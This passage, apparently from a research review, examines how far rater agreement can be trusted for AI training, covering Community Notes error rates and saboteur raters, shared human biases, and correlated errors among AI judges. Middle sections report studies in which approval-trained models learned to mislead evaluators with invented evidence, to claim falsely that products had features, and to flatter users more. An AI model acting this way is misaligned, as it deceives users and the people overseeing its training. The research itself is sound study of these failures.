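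The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of platforms, published a widely cited estimate of how many good notes go unpublished in *Rated Not Helpful* (2024). Of 283 misleading posts about US elections, 209 (74%) had an accurate note that X was not showing users. The Center reports the 74% as a share of accurate notes, but it is a share of posts.

The Center's researchers started with over a million notes and kept those written between January and late August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". They kept only posts whose notes had received at least 150 ratings in total, which left 3,192. Of these, 470 were in English and made checkable claims about US elections or candidates. The researchers found that independent fact-checkers had judged the claims in 283 of these posts false or misleading. They counted a note as accurate if it explained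 what was wrong with the post, linked to a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check.

X showed a note on 20 of the 283 posts, and the Center does not say what happened with the remaining 54. If none of those 54 had an accurate note, and all 20 visible notes were accurate, then X failed to show an accurate note on 209 of the 229 posts that had one, or 91%.

Neither figure applies to Community Notes in general. The sample covers one of the most partisan subjects on the platform. Of the 209 posts, 79 claimed that the 2020 election was stolen and 73 claimed that Democrats were importing illegal voters. The requirement of 150 ratings selects posts that attracted attention, though it also makes a shortage of raters a less likely explanation. The finding is most useful as evidence about checkable, politically charged claims, where one side's refusal to endorse a correction can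 keep it unpublished however well it is supported.

Simulations can measure both kinds of error, because the researcher decides in advance which notes are good. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings and distinguished four error rates. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proposed notes are helpful, and that the system publishes 150 of the helpful notes and 70 of the unhelpful ones:

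| Error rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that go unpublished | 150/300 = 50% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 70/700 = 10% |
| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 70/220 = 32% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 150/780 = 19% |

The first two rates determine how strong a verdict is as evidence. In the example, agreement is fairly strong evidence that a note is helpful, but lack of agreement is only weak evidence that it is unhelpful. A helpful note is five times as likely as an unhelpful one to be published, so publication raises the chance that a note is helpful from 30% to 68%. A helpful note is 0.56 times as likely as an unhelpful one to go unpublished, so non-publication lowers the chance only to 19%.

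Truong and colleagues found a similar imbalance. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of helpful notes and published 2.7% of unhelpful ones. They then simulated 20,000 notes with ratings spread as unevenly as on X, averaging about 92 per note. The algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in every setting they tried, and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in how generous they were. It rarely published more than 20% of unhelpful notes, but when notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

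Both suppression and pollution fell when raters mostly judged notes from the opposite side, which supports the idea behind bridging. Real raters could produce larger errors, because the simulated raters follow the same equation that the algorithm assumes. The simulation assigns each note a number for helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy. An accurate note that adds nothing to a post would count as unhelpful, so the pollution rate doesn't contradict the vaccine audit.

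### What weakens agreement in a live system

On X, anyone who joins Community Notes can choose which notes to rate, so a few people can decide whether a note appears to have broad support. Truong and colleagues simulated this with saboteurs who rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, only unhelpful notes were published. A minority of 5% to 20% could also suppress chosen notes, such as those leaning towards one side.

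X's algorithm has a filter that discards raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. In simulations, it removed most saboteurs while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they influenced the verdicts enough to no longer stand out. Real saboteurs would probably do less damage, because the simulated ones always knew which notes deserved publication.

Very active raters can also have a large influence without bad intent. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were more sharply divided by party than less active raters. When the researchers removed the ten most active people and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status.

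That is a lot of influence for ten people, but the study did not compare it with the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random. Some notes close to the threshold would probably change status after any loss of data. A developer who trains a reward model on these verdicts could test for this by repeatedly deleting random ratings, then discard the notes whose status keeps changing.

Publication changes how people rate a note. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), 13,202 of 43,782 published notes, or 30.2%, later lost their helpful status and disappeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note was published. People who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, while those who had usually disagreed became less so. Notes about health and politics were more likely than others to disappear, and notes about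 science and the economy were less likely.

Raters who had usually disagreed with the writer supplied only 7.9% of ratings in the four hours before and after publication. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without these raters, the notes that had disappeared gained the most in estimated helpfulness. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating caused much of the loss and that poor quality is a less likely cause. This is plausible because the opposing raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. But removing a note's critics tends to raise its score whether or not the critics are right.

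Chance may also explain some of the disappearances. X shows a note once its score passes the threshold, so some notes will pass because their first few raters happened to be unusually favourable. Later ratings would lower those scores even if nobody reacted to the notes being shown publicly. Either way, a note's early status is a less reliable training label than its status after X locks it, usually after two weeks.

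Raters in a minority may also start to go along with the majority. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) argue that consensus-based moderation pressures them to do so, and would rather weight raters by their demonstrated reliability than by how often they agree with others. X's rules do create an incentive to conform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate explains that new contributors can't write notes until they reach a Rating Impact score of five, and that they gain points when their ratings match a note's final status. Someone who thinks a note is misleading but expects X to publish it therefore gains by rating it helpful. That rating makes the agreement look broader, but reflects only a guess about what others think. It is unclear how many raters respond to this incentive.

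### Judgements without an answer key

Hired raters are more like the people in Allen and colleagues' study than like the volunteers on X. The developer decides who sees each item, which makes it much harder for an organised group to target particular responses. The problems of the live system are more relevant when a developer trains on feedback from a chatbot's users, who decide when to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

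Shi and colleagues' results also fit the earlier point that a panel's diversity has to suit the question, since political mixture was much more strongly associated with quality in political articles than in scientific ones. A panel of Democrats and Republicans may add little when the question is whether a condolence letter sounds sincere. Recently bereaved people might be more useful for that, whatever their politics.

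It is harder to say whether agreement about tone or helpfulness would be right as often as agreement about news. Among articles on which all three of Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers gave the same verdict, the crowd rated a randomly chosen true article higher than one that was not true 90% to 92% of the time. Among articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed, this fell to between 74% and 78%. The crowd may have been worse at judging these articles, or the fact-checkers' majority verdict may have been a poorer standard. For the tone of a letter, there may be no better standard than what readers think, in which case a developer could not tell these explanations apart.

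The vaccine audit gives some reason for optimism about helpfulness ratings, because X's raters had judged whether notes were helpful and the experts found that nearly all the notes in the sample were accurate. But those raters could check a note's claims against its cited sources. Raters can't do the same for a joke or an apology, so their approval depends more on their own reactions. That is a problem only if the developer wants to know more than what different communities like.

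The results on unpublished notes are a reason for caution about requiring cross-group agreement in judgements of harm. As with an accurate election note that only one side endorses, the lack of wider agreement is weak evidence against the earlier rater who alone recognised a coded insult. A developer who accepted an objection only when several groups shared it would discard hers.

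## What do human raters still share when their backgrounds differ?

Raters from different backgrounds still share most of the same rating pipeline, and each stage can make them agree for reasons unrelated to which response is better. Weaknesses that most people have, such as a liking for flattery, can have the same effect.

### Platform, language and screening

Researchers at Meta built the Community Alignment dataset from 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. The researchers wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education. But they hired everyone through one data-labelling platform, wrote the instructions in English, and asked for written comments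 in English so that managers could check them. Everyone therefore needed some English. About half of the French raters had started or finished a graduate degree. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers assembled subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education.

Because raters had to speak English, the French and Indian raters in this dataset may have more in common than French and Indian people generally do. The researchers warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English, but they did not test how much the requirement changed the ratings.

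Screening can increase agreement among raters without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 60% of applicants like short answers, 40% like long ones, and the developer's test favours short answers. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second pass, 82% of the people hired will like short answers. When two responses differ only in length, two random applicants would agree 52% of the time, but two hired raters would agree 70% of the time. The test could have this effect in every country, so the panel might look as international as before. InstructGPT's screening carries this risk because it favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers.

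The Community Alignment researchers used a safer kind of test, which people of any taste can pass if they pay attention. In one example, a user asks for a school essay, and only one of the four responses is an essay, while the others are about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. But auditors also graded the reasons raters gave for their choices, which may have favoured people who explain themselves the way the auditors would. In all, the researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

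A sensible reason is also weak evidence that a rater chose carefully. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One person had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate. An auditor who read that explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. The page showed only one response, however, so participants had to notice the swap from memory.

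### Written instructions

Instructions can specify which features of a response raters should prefer. In the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues asked people rating computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. If raters from many countries then prefer the program with more comments, their agreement shows that they followed the guidelines. This is useful if the developer wants comments, but it isn't independent evidence that comments make the program better.

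Asking for personal opinions avoids this. Community Alignment told raters to rely only on their own views and to ignore what the company might value. But even neutral instructions must be worded somehow, and Coyne points to a large literature in which tiny changes to a question substantially change people's answers. Wu cites research that found similar effects of wording and display on preference ratings for AI training.

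Developers could measure the effect of instructions in their own project by writing two versions and assigning them to raters at random. Comparing datasets can't isolate this effect, because datasets with different instructions usually also differ in prompts, responses and raters.

### Candidate responses

Raters can only disagree about differences between the responses they see. Community Alignment gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular and one is clearer, believers and atheists may all choose the clearer one. They agree about clarity, but their choice doesn't show whether they want religious comfort. If the two responses are also equally clear, people will choose almost at random and agreement will be low. Similar responses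 therefore raise agreement only when people judge the remaining differences in the same way.

The researchers tested whether AI models offer enough variety. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B.

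Most of the prompts tested two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity. People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, while differences between countries were small. Recruiting raters by nationality alone would therefore be a poor way to capture this disagreement.

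The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned this way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

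Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by asking a model the same question several times. The researchers report that 60% to 80% of sets of four such responses contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models suggest a slightly higher range of 70% to 85%, since 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. When the researchers instead asked for four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming either kind, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% a survival-oriented one. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

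To see whether the extra variety affected training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred one value, and they trained models on its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that a trained 8-billion-parameter model expressed the value more than the original model did, with 50% meaning no change. These results are for Direct Preference Optimization, one of four training methods they tried.

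| Preferred value | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

No people took part in the experiment, so it shows only what a model can learn from each set of responses. Still, a simulated rater that always preferred traditional answers had almost no effect on a model trained on one model's independent responses. Using responses from 21 models helped only a little, probably because different models often give similar answers, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes. Deliberately varying the responses will probably lower agreement between groups, but any remaining agreement will be more informative because the groups had a chance to disagree.

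### Time limits

Raters with too little time to check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators also saw a model's answer and its argument. They were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The study did not vary the time limit, so we don't know how much a longer limit would have helped.

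In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They mostly relied on simple tests, about 2.4 per program. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with one another, but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If they had erred independently, the correlation between two students would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement must therefore have come from something other than correctness. Similar tests are a likely reason, since their ratings correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. The students also had similar training, but experienced programmers with only ten minutes might well start with the same easy tests.

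### Help from AI tools

AI suggestions can increase agreement a great deal. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with five people labelling each. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of labels from GPT-4, and some saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also applied:

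| Raters who applied the label | No AI help | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels produced the 38%. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people failed checks of their understanding about as often as before. The suggestions also changed the results. The crowd found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data when it worked without help, and 19 when it saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

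When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, the crowd's labels moved towards that model's labels instead. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, each assisted crowd scored 0.79 against the model whose suggestions it saw, while the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. The suggestions may have reminded people of some themes they had missed, but they can't all have corrected mistakes, because the two models' labels sometimes conflicted.

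Choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. Developers may also not know when raters are using AI. Community Alignment removed some raters suspected of using AI to write their explanations, but a rater who only asks a chatbot which response to choose leaves no text to examine.

### Weaknesses that most people have

Raters would still share some biases even if they all worked under different conditions. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Flattery is hard for its targets to notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted flattering models more and rated them as less biased.

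The newest evidence suggests that raters reward flattery less consistently than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far responses in three datasets validated the user's claims. In a test, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of items. The researchers then compared the responses that people had preferred with those they had rejected:

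| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equal | Preferred response less validating | More validating, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Validation is often appropriate because users are often right, so the cases where they are wrong are more revealing. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more validating response won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Community Alignment, think the instructions and the role given to raters partly explain the contrast. This is plausible, but the datasets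 also differ in their users, questions and responses. The results still suggest that the amount of flattery people reward can vary.

Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. For example, the split in HH-RLHF corresponds to a reward gap of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. With the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of answer by exp(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and the answers are otherwise equally good, the odds rise more than 30-fold, so a model that gave the more validating answer 10% of the time would give it 79% of the time.

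Such changes have happened in real products. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, mentions that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering.

Some of a reward model's bias towards long answers may come from the base model or the training process rather than from human raters. Wu trained reward models on data in which half the labels had been flipped at random, so the labels contained no information about which response was better. The models' scores still correlated with length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for models trained on clean labels).

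### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained small language models to raise their scores from automatic judges that stood in for human approval. They then asked real people to evaluate the answers without saying which came from the trained model. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three experiments, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted more wrong answers:

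| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

Later work casts doubt on whether this happens in ordinary training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. The original researchers told the critics that they had deliberately limited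 the reward models' information, because real people often can't read everything either.

The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but not everything about the original result. The critics tested only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

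Wen and colleagues' measurements of people are still valid, but they apply to training in which the judge can't check the answer. They don't show that training on hired raters' judgements usually makes models more misleading. Giving the reward model the passage may be a remedy, since it seems to have made correct answers a better way to earn reward than persuasive ones.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models trained for users' immediate satisfaction in a simulated online shop. The shopper wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled the assistant's information about the cheapest product. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

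A more varied panel of shoppers would not help much here, because people from every background want the cheap product to have the feature. Asking them after the product arrives would probably help more.

### A model of quality and bias

A simple model shows how much a developer can gain by adding groups. Suppose a group's rating of a response is the sum of three parts: the response's true quality, a bias that all groups share, and a bias particular to that group. The three are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 1. The reward is the average rating from G groups. Then

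quality gained per extra point of reward = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/G).

The numerator is the variance of quality and the denominator is the variance of the reward. Averaging divides the variance of the group biases by G but leaves the shared bias as it was. The rest of each extra point of reward comes from bias:

| Groups | Quality | Shared bias | Group biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
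| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

More groups always help, but with diminishing returns, and quality never accounts for more than 0.67 of a point. Shared bias also accounts for more of each point as groups are added, because group biases account for less, but its contribution is always half that of quality. The same limit applies to the effective number of raters. Two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or one third, so any number of groups is worth at most three independent ones.

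Rewarding agreement more strictly doesn't remove the shared bias. If flattery raises every group's rating by one point, it raises the lowest rating by one point too. It would also raise the response's intercept in the Community Notes model.

The variances are invented, and the model makes several assumptions that may fail:

- It leaves out individual error, such as people's inconsistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If each of four groups had only one rater, and individual error had a variance of 1, the gain in quality would fall from 0.57 to 0.50. With many raters per group it would return almost to 0.57.
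- It assumes that group biases are independent. If some groups share a bias, four groups may be worth only two or three.
- It treats every difference between groups as bias. If one group simply wants religious comfort and another doesn't, averaging removes a preference that the developer may want to keep.
- It assumes that the relationship between reward and quality stays the same however hard a developer trains the language model.

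The last assumption is the most doubtful. With four groups, choosing the highest-rated of 100 responses gives an average quality about 1.9 points above the mean. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains a trick that adds ten points to every group's rating without changing the response's quality. A developer who searches 100,000 responses will find about ten with the trick, and one of those will almost certainly be rated highest. Its quality will be only about 1.1 points above the mean, so searching a thousand times as many responses produces a worse answer. Without the trick, the larger search would have given a quality about 3.3 points above the mean.

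### What a developer can vary

A developer can vary most of the pipeline, though something usually remains in common:

| Shared cause | What a developer can change | What probably remains |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and language | Recruit through several channels and translate the instructions | Everyone is willing to do this kind of work |
| Screening | Test attention and knowledge instead of taste | Everyone has passed some test |
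| Instructions | Assign different wordings at random | Everyone answers the same basic question |
| Candidate responses | Ask for deliberate variety, and include some written by people | Nobody can choose an answer that is missing |
| Time | Give some raters much longer, or ask again after they have used the answer | Some claims are too hard for anyone to check |
| AI help | Give raters different tools, or none | Different tools may make the same mistakes |
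| Liking for flattery, confidence or length | Measure it and correct the reward | People from most backgrounds still have it |

Varying the pipeline between groups turns some of their shared bias into bias that averaging can reduce. Suppose half of the shared bias in the four-group model comes from a single AI tool. If each group used a different tool, and the tools' biases were independent, the quality gained per point of reward would rise from 0.57 to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1.25/4), or 0.64. Keeping the same tool and doubling the number of groups would raise it only to 0.62.

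Random assignment also lets a developer measure how much agreement the pipeline produces. If two raters with the same AI tool agree on 80% of comparisons, and two with different tools agree on 65%, the shared tool accounts for 15 percentage points of agreement. This works only if the developer assigns the tools without regard to background. If all the Brazilian raters had one tool and all the Italian raters another, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of nationality.

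Recruiting different raters won't remove a bias that nearly everyone has, but a developer can still measure it. For flattery, the developer could take an answer, add a compliment to the user, and ask raters to compare the two versions. If most people prefer the version with the compliment, the developer can lower the reward for such compliments by a corresponding amount. To find biases that nobody has thought to test for, developers need some answers they can check without asking raters, such as programs they can run or predictions they can later compare with what happened.

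## How much is agreement worth when the raters are AI models with similar training?

AI raters have no nationality, age or upbringing, so developers who want AI raters with different backgrounds usually combine models from different companies. They hope that models trained differently will make different mistakes, but these models share much of their training text and may share mistakes too.

### Nine models, about two votes

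Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine AI models from seven developers loses this way. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

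The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of raters, nine such models are worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine raters with the same error rates as the real models on easy, medium and hard pairs, but with independent errors. Their majority was right on about 94% of pairs.

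The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding some randomness to the models' answers barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised it to 0.46. Kohli also tried RewardBench, a test in which raters choose between two chatbot responses, one of which is known to be better. This is much closer to what a reward model learns from. The correlation there was 0.44, so the nine models were worth 2.0 independent ones. The panel chose the better response 92.7% of the time, and the best single model did so 95.5% of the time.

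More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much. Kohli tried one method that infers each model's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another that uses the answer key to give more accurate models more weight. Across four tasks, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which accounts for overlap between the models' errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another task. This is expected, since no set of weights can recover the right answer when all nine models give the same wrong one.

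### Errors by whose standard?

In the main task, a model is "wrong" when it disagrees with the most common human answer, which isn't always a mistake. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and 36 of these were in the third of pairs that most divided people. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings that all the models favour.

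This can't explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent raters, and the answers in RewardBench don't come from a vote.

Kohli estimates that a human panel would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same kind of task. This figure is less reliable because Kohli drew ten labels for each pair at random from the pooled human labels, treating people as interchangeable. It therefore can't show whether people with similar backgrounds make the same mistakes. The answer key is also biased towards people. If 80 of the 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and the models that read it properly are all marked wrong. The comparison therefore counts errors shared by most models but not those shared by most people.

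Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same three language tasks and again found about two effective votes. They also measured how closely the split among the models matches the split among people. The 32 models did as well on this as two to four randomly chosen people would. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, the models did only as well as 1.5 people. A developer who wants to know what share of people find a comment toxic would therefore learn more by asking two people than by asking all 32 models. Treating people as independent draws is reasonable here because the target is public opinion.

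### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on shared errors, covering the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who answered wrongly would also choose those options more often.

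Pairs of models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be common to all of them. Shared errors also affect how models rate each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers counted as correct if both models gave them, so weaker models looked better than they were.

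Company names are also an unreliable guide to how similar models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Several other studies compare error correlations within and between model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers AI raters that checked product data for online shops. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) covers 15 models judging whether claims were true, and *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) covers models solving maths and science problems.

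| Source | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation between raters' errors every time, but the errors were still far from independent. Even at 0.26, the lowest correlation in the table, a panel of any size is worth fewer than four independent raters.

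When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent raters. Seven of the nine models chosen at random would have been equivalent to 2.09 on average, so keeping one model per family did not help. The most accurate models tended to get the same hard pairs wrong, and the highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

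A lower correlation may also do little to reduce shared errors. If two raters accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two raters each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each rater's error rate to 16% reduces it to 7.4%. So a modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than switching to a less correlated rater.

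Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit in practice. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second kind, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

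It seems better to choose models by how their errors overlap than by who made them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. On every task, they found replacements that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. These swaps removed models ranked in the top six for accuracy and added models ranked 15th or lower. But they chose from thousands of possible panels and measured accuracy on the same items they used to choose the panels, so the gains look larger than they would be on new items. A developer would also need an answer key to choose models this way.

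### Can one model play several people?

A cheaper option is to give one model several personas, for example by telling it to answer first as a retired farmer and then as a young nurse. This adds independent votes only if the personas change which items the model gets wrong.

A strong model may hardly respond to being given different personas. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% under six personas, which were defined by attitude (strict, lenient, concerned with safety and so on) rather than demographics. Each persona made 64,824 judgements. If each had made its errors on a separate random selection of items, chance alone would typically have spread the six scores over about 0.3 percentage points, rather than the 0.08 observed. The personas therefore probably got mostly the same items wrong.

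Richer personas may do somewhat better. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, asked three models which of two stories was more like a third. Each model answered as 18 specialists, such as a postcolonial critic, and 13 lay people, such as a taxi driver. The specialists were slightly less accurate individually, but their errors were less correlated (0.39, compared with 0.46 for the lay characters). At those correlations, the 18 specialists are worth about 2.4 independent raters and the 13 lay characters about 2.0.

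Voting across all 31 characters raised the accuracy of the best model, Gemma, from 71.9% to 74.5%. Some of that gain may come simply from asking more than once, because these figures compare characters only with one another, not with a model that answers repeatedly without a persona. Picking the best characters did not help on new stories. A set of eight scored 82% on the 200 stories used to choose it but 70.5% on new ones, about the same as the whole cast.

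Demographic personas have a more basic problem, because the model may not know how the group would answer. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group sometimes moved its predictions in the wrong direction, and that the method failed for some groups, such as people over 50. Disagreement between personas could therefore come from the model's stereotypes rather than differences in what people know or value.

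No study seems to have directly tested whether demographic personas make errors more independent. Such a test would compare the error correlation between personas of one model with the correlation between repeated runs of the same model without a persona. Kohli mentions that personas might change the results, but did not test them.

### Why agreement can still work in mathematics

Liu found that agreement between AI models can be very reliable, even though the models' errors were more correlated than those of Kohli's panel. Four models from different companies answered the competition-style math problems in MATH-500 without seeing one another's work. All four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time.

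The difference lies mostly in how many wrong answers are available. Models that fail on a maths problem can end up with many different numbers, so they may all be wrong without agreeing. When raters choose between two responses, everyone who is wrong must choose the same one. Liu expresses this as

P(all M models give the same wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M models are wrong),

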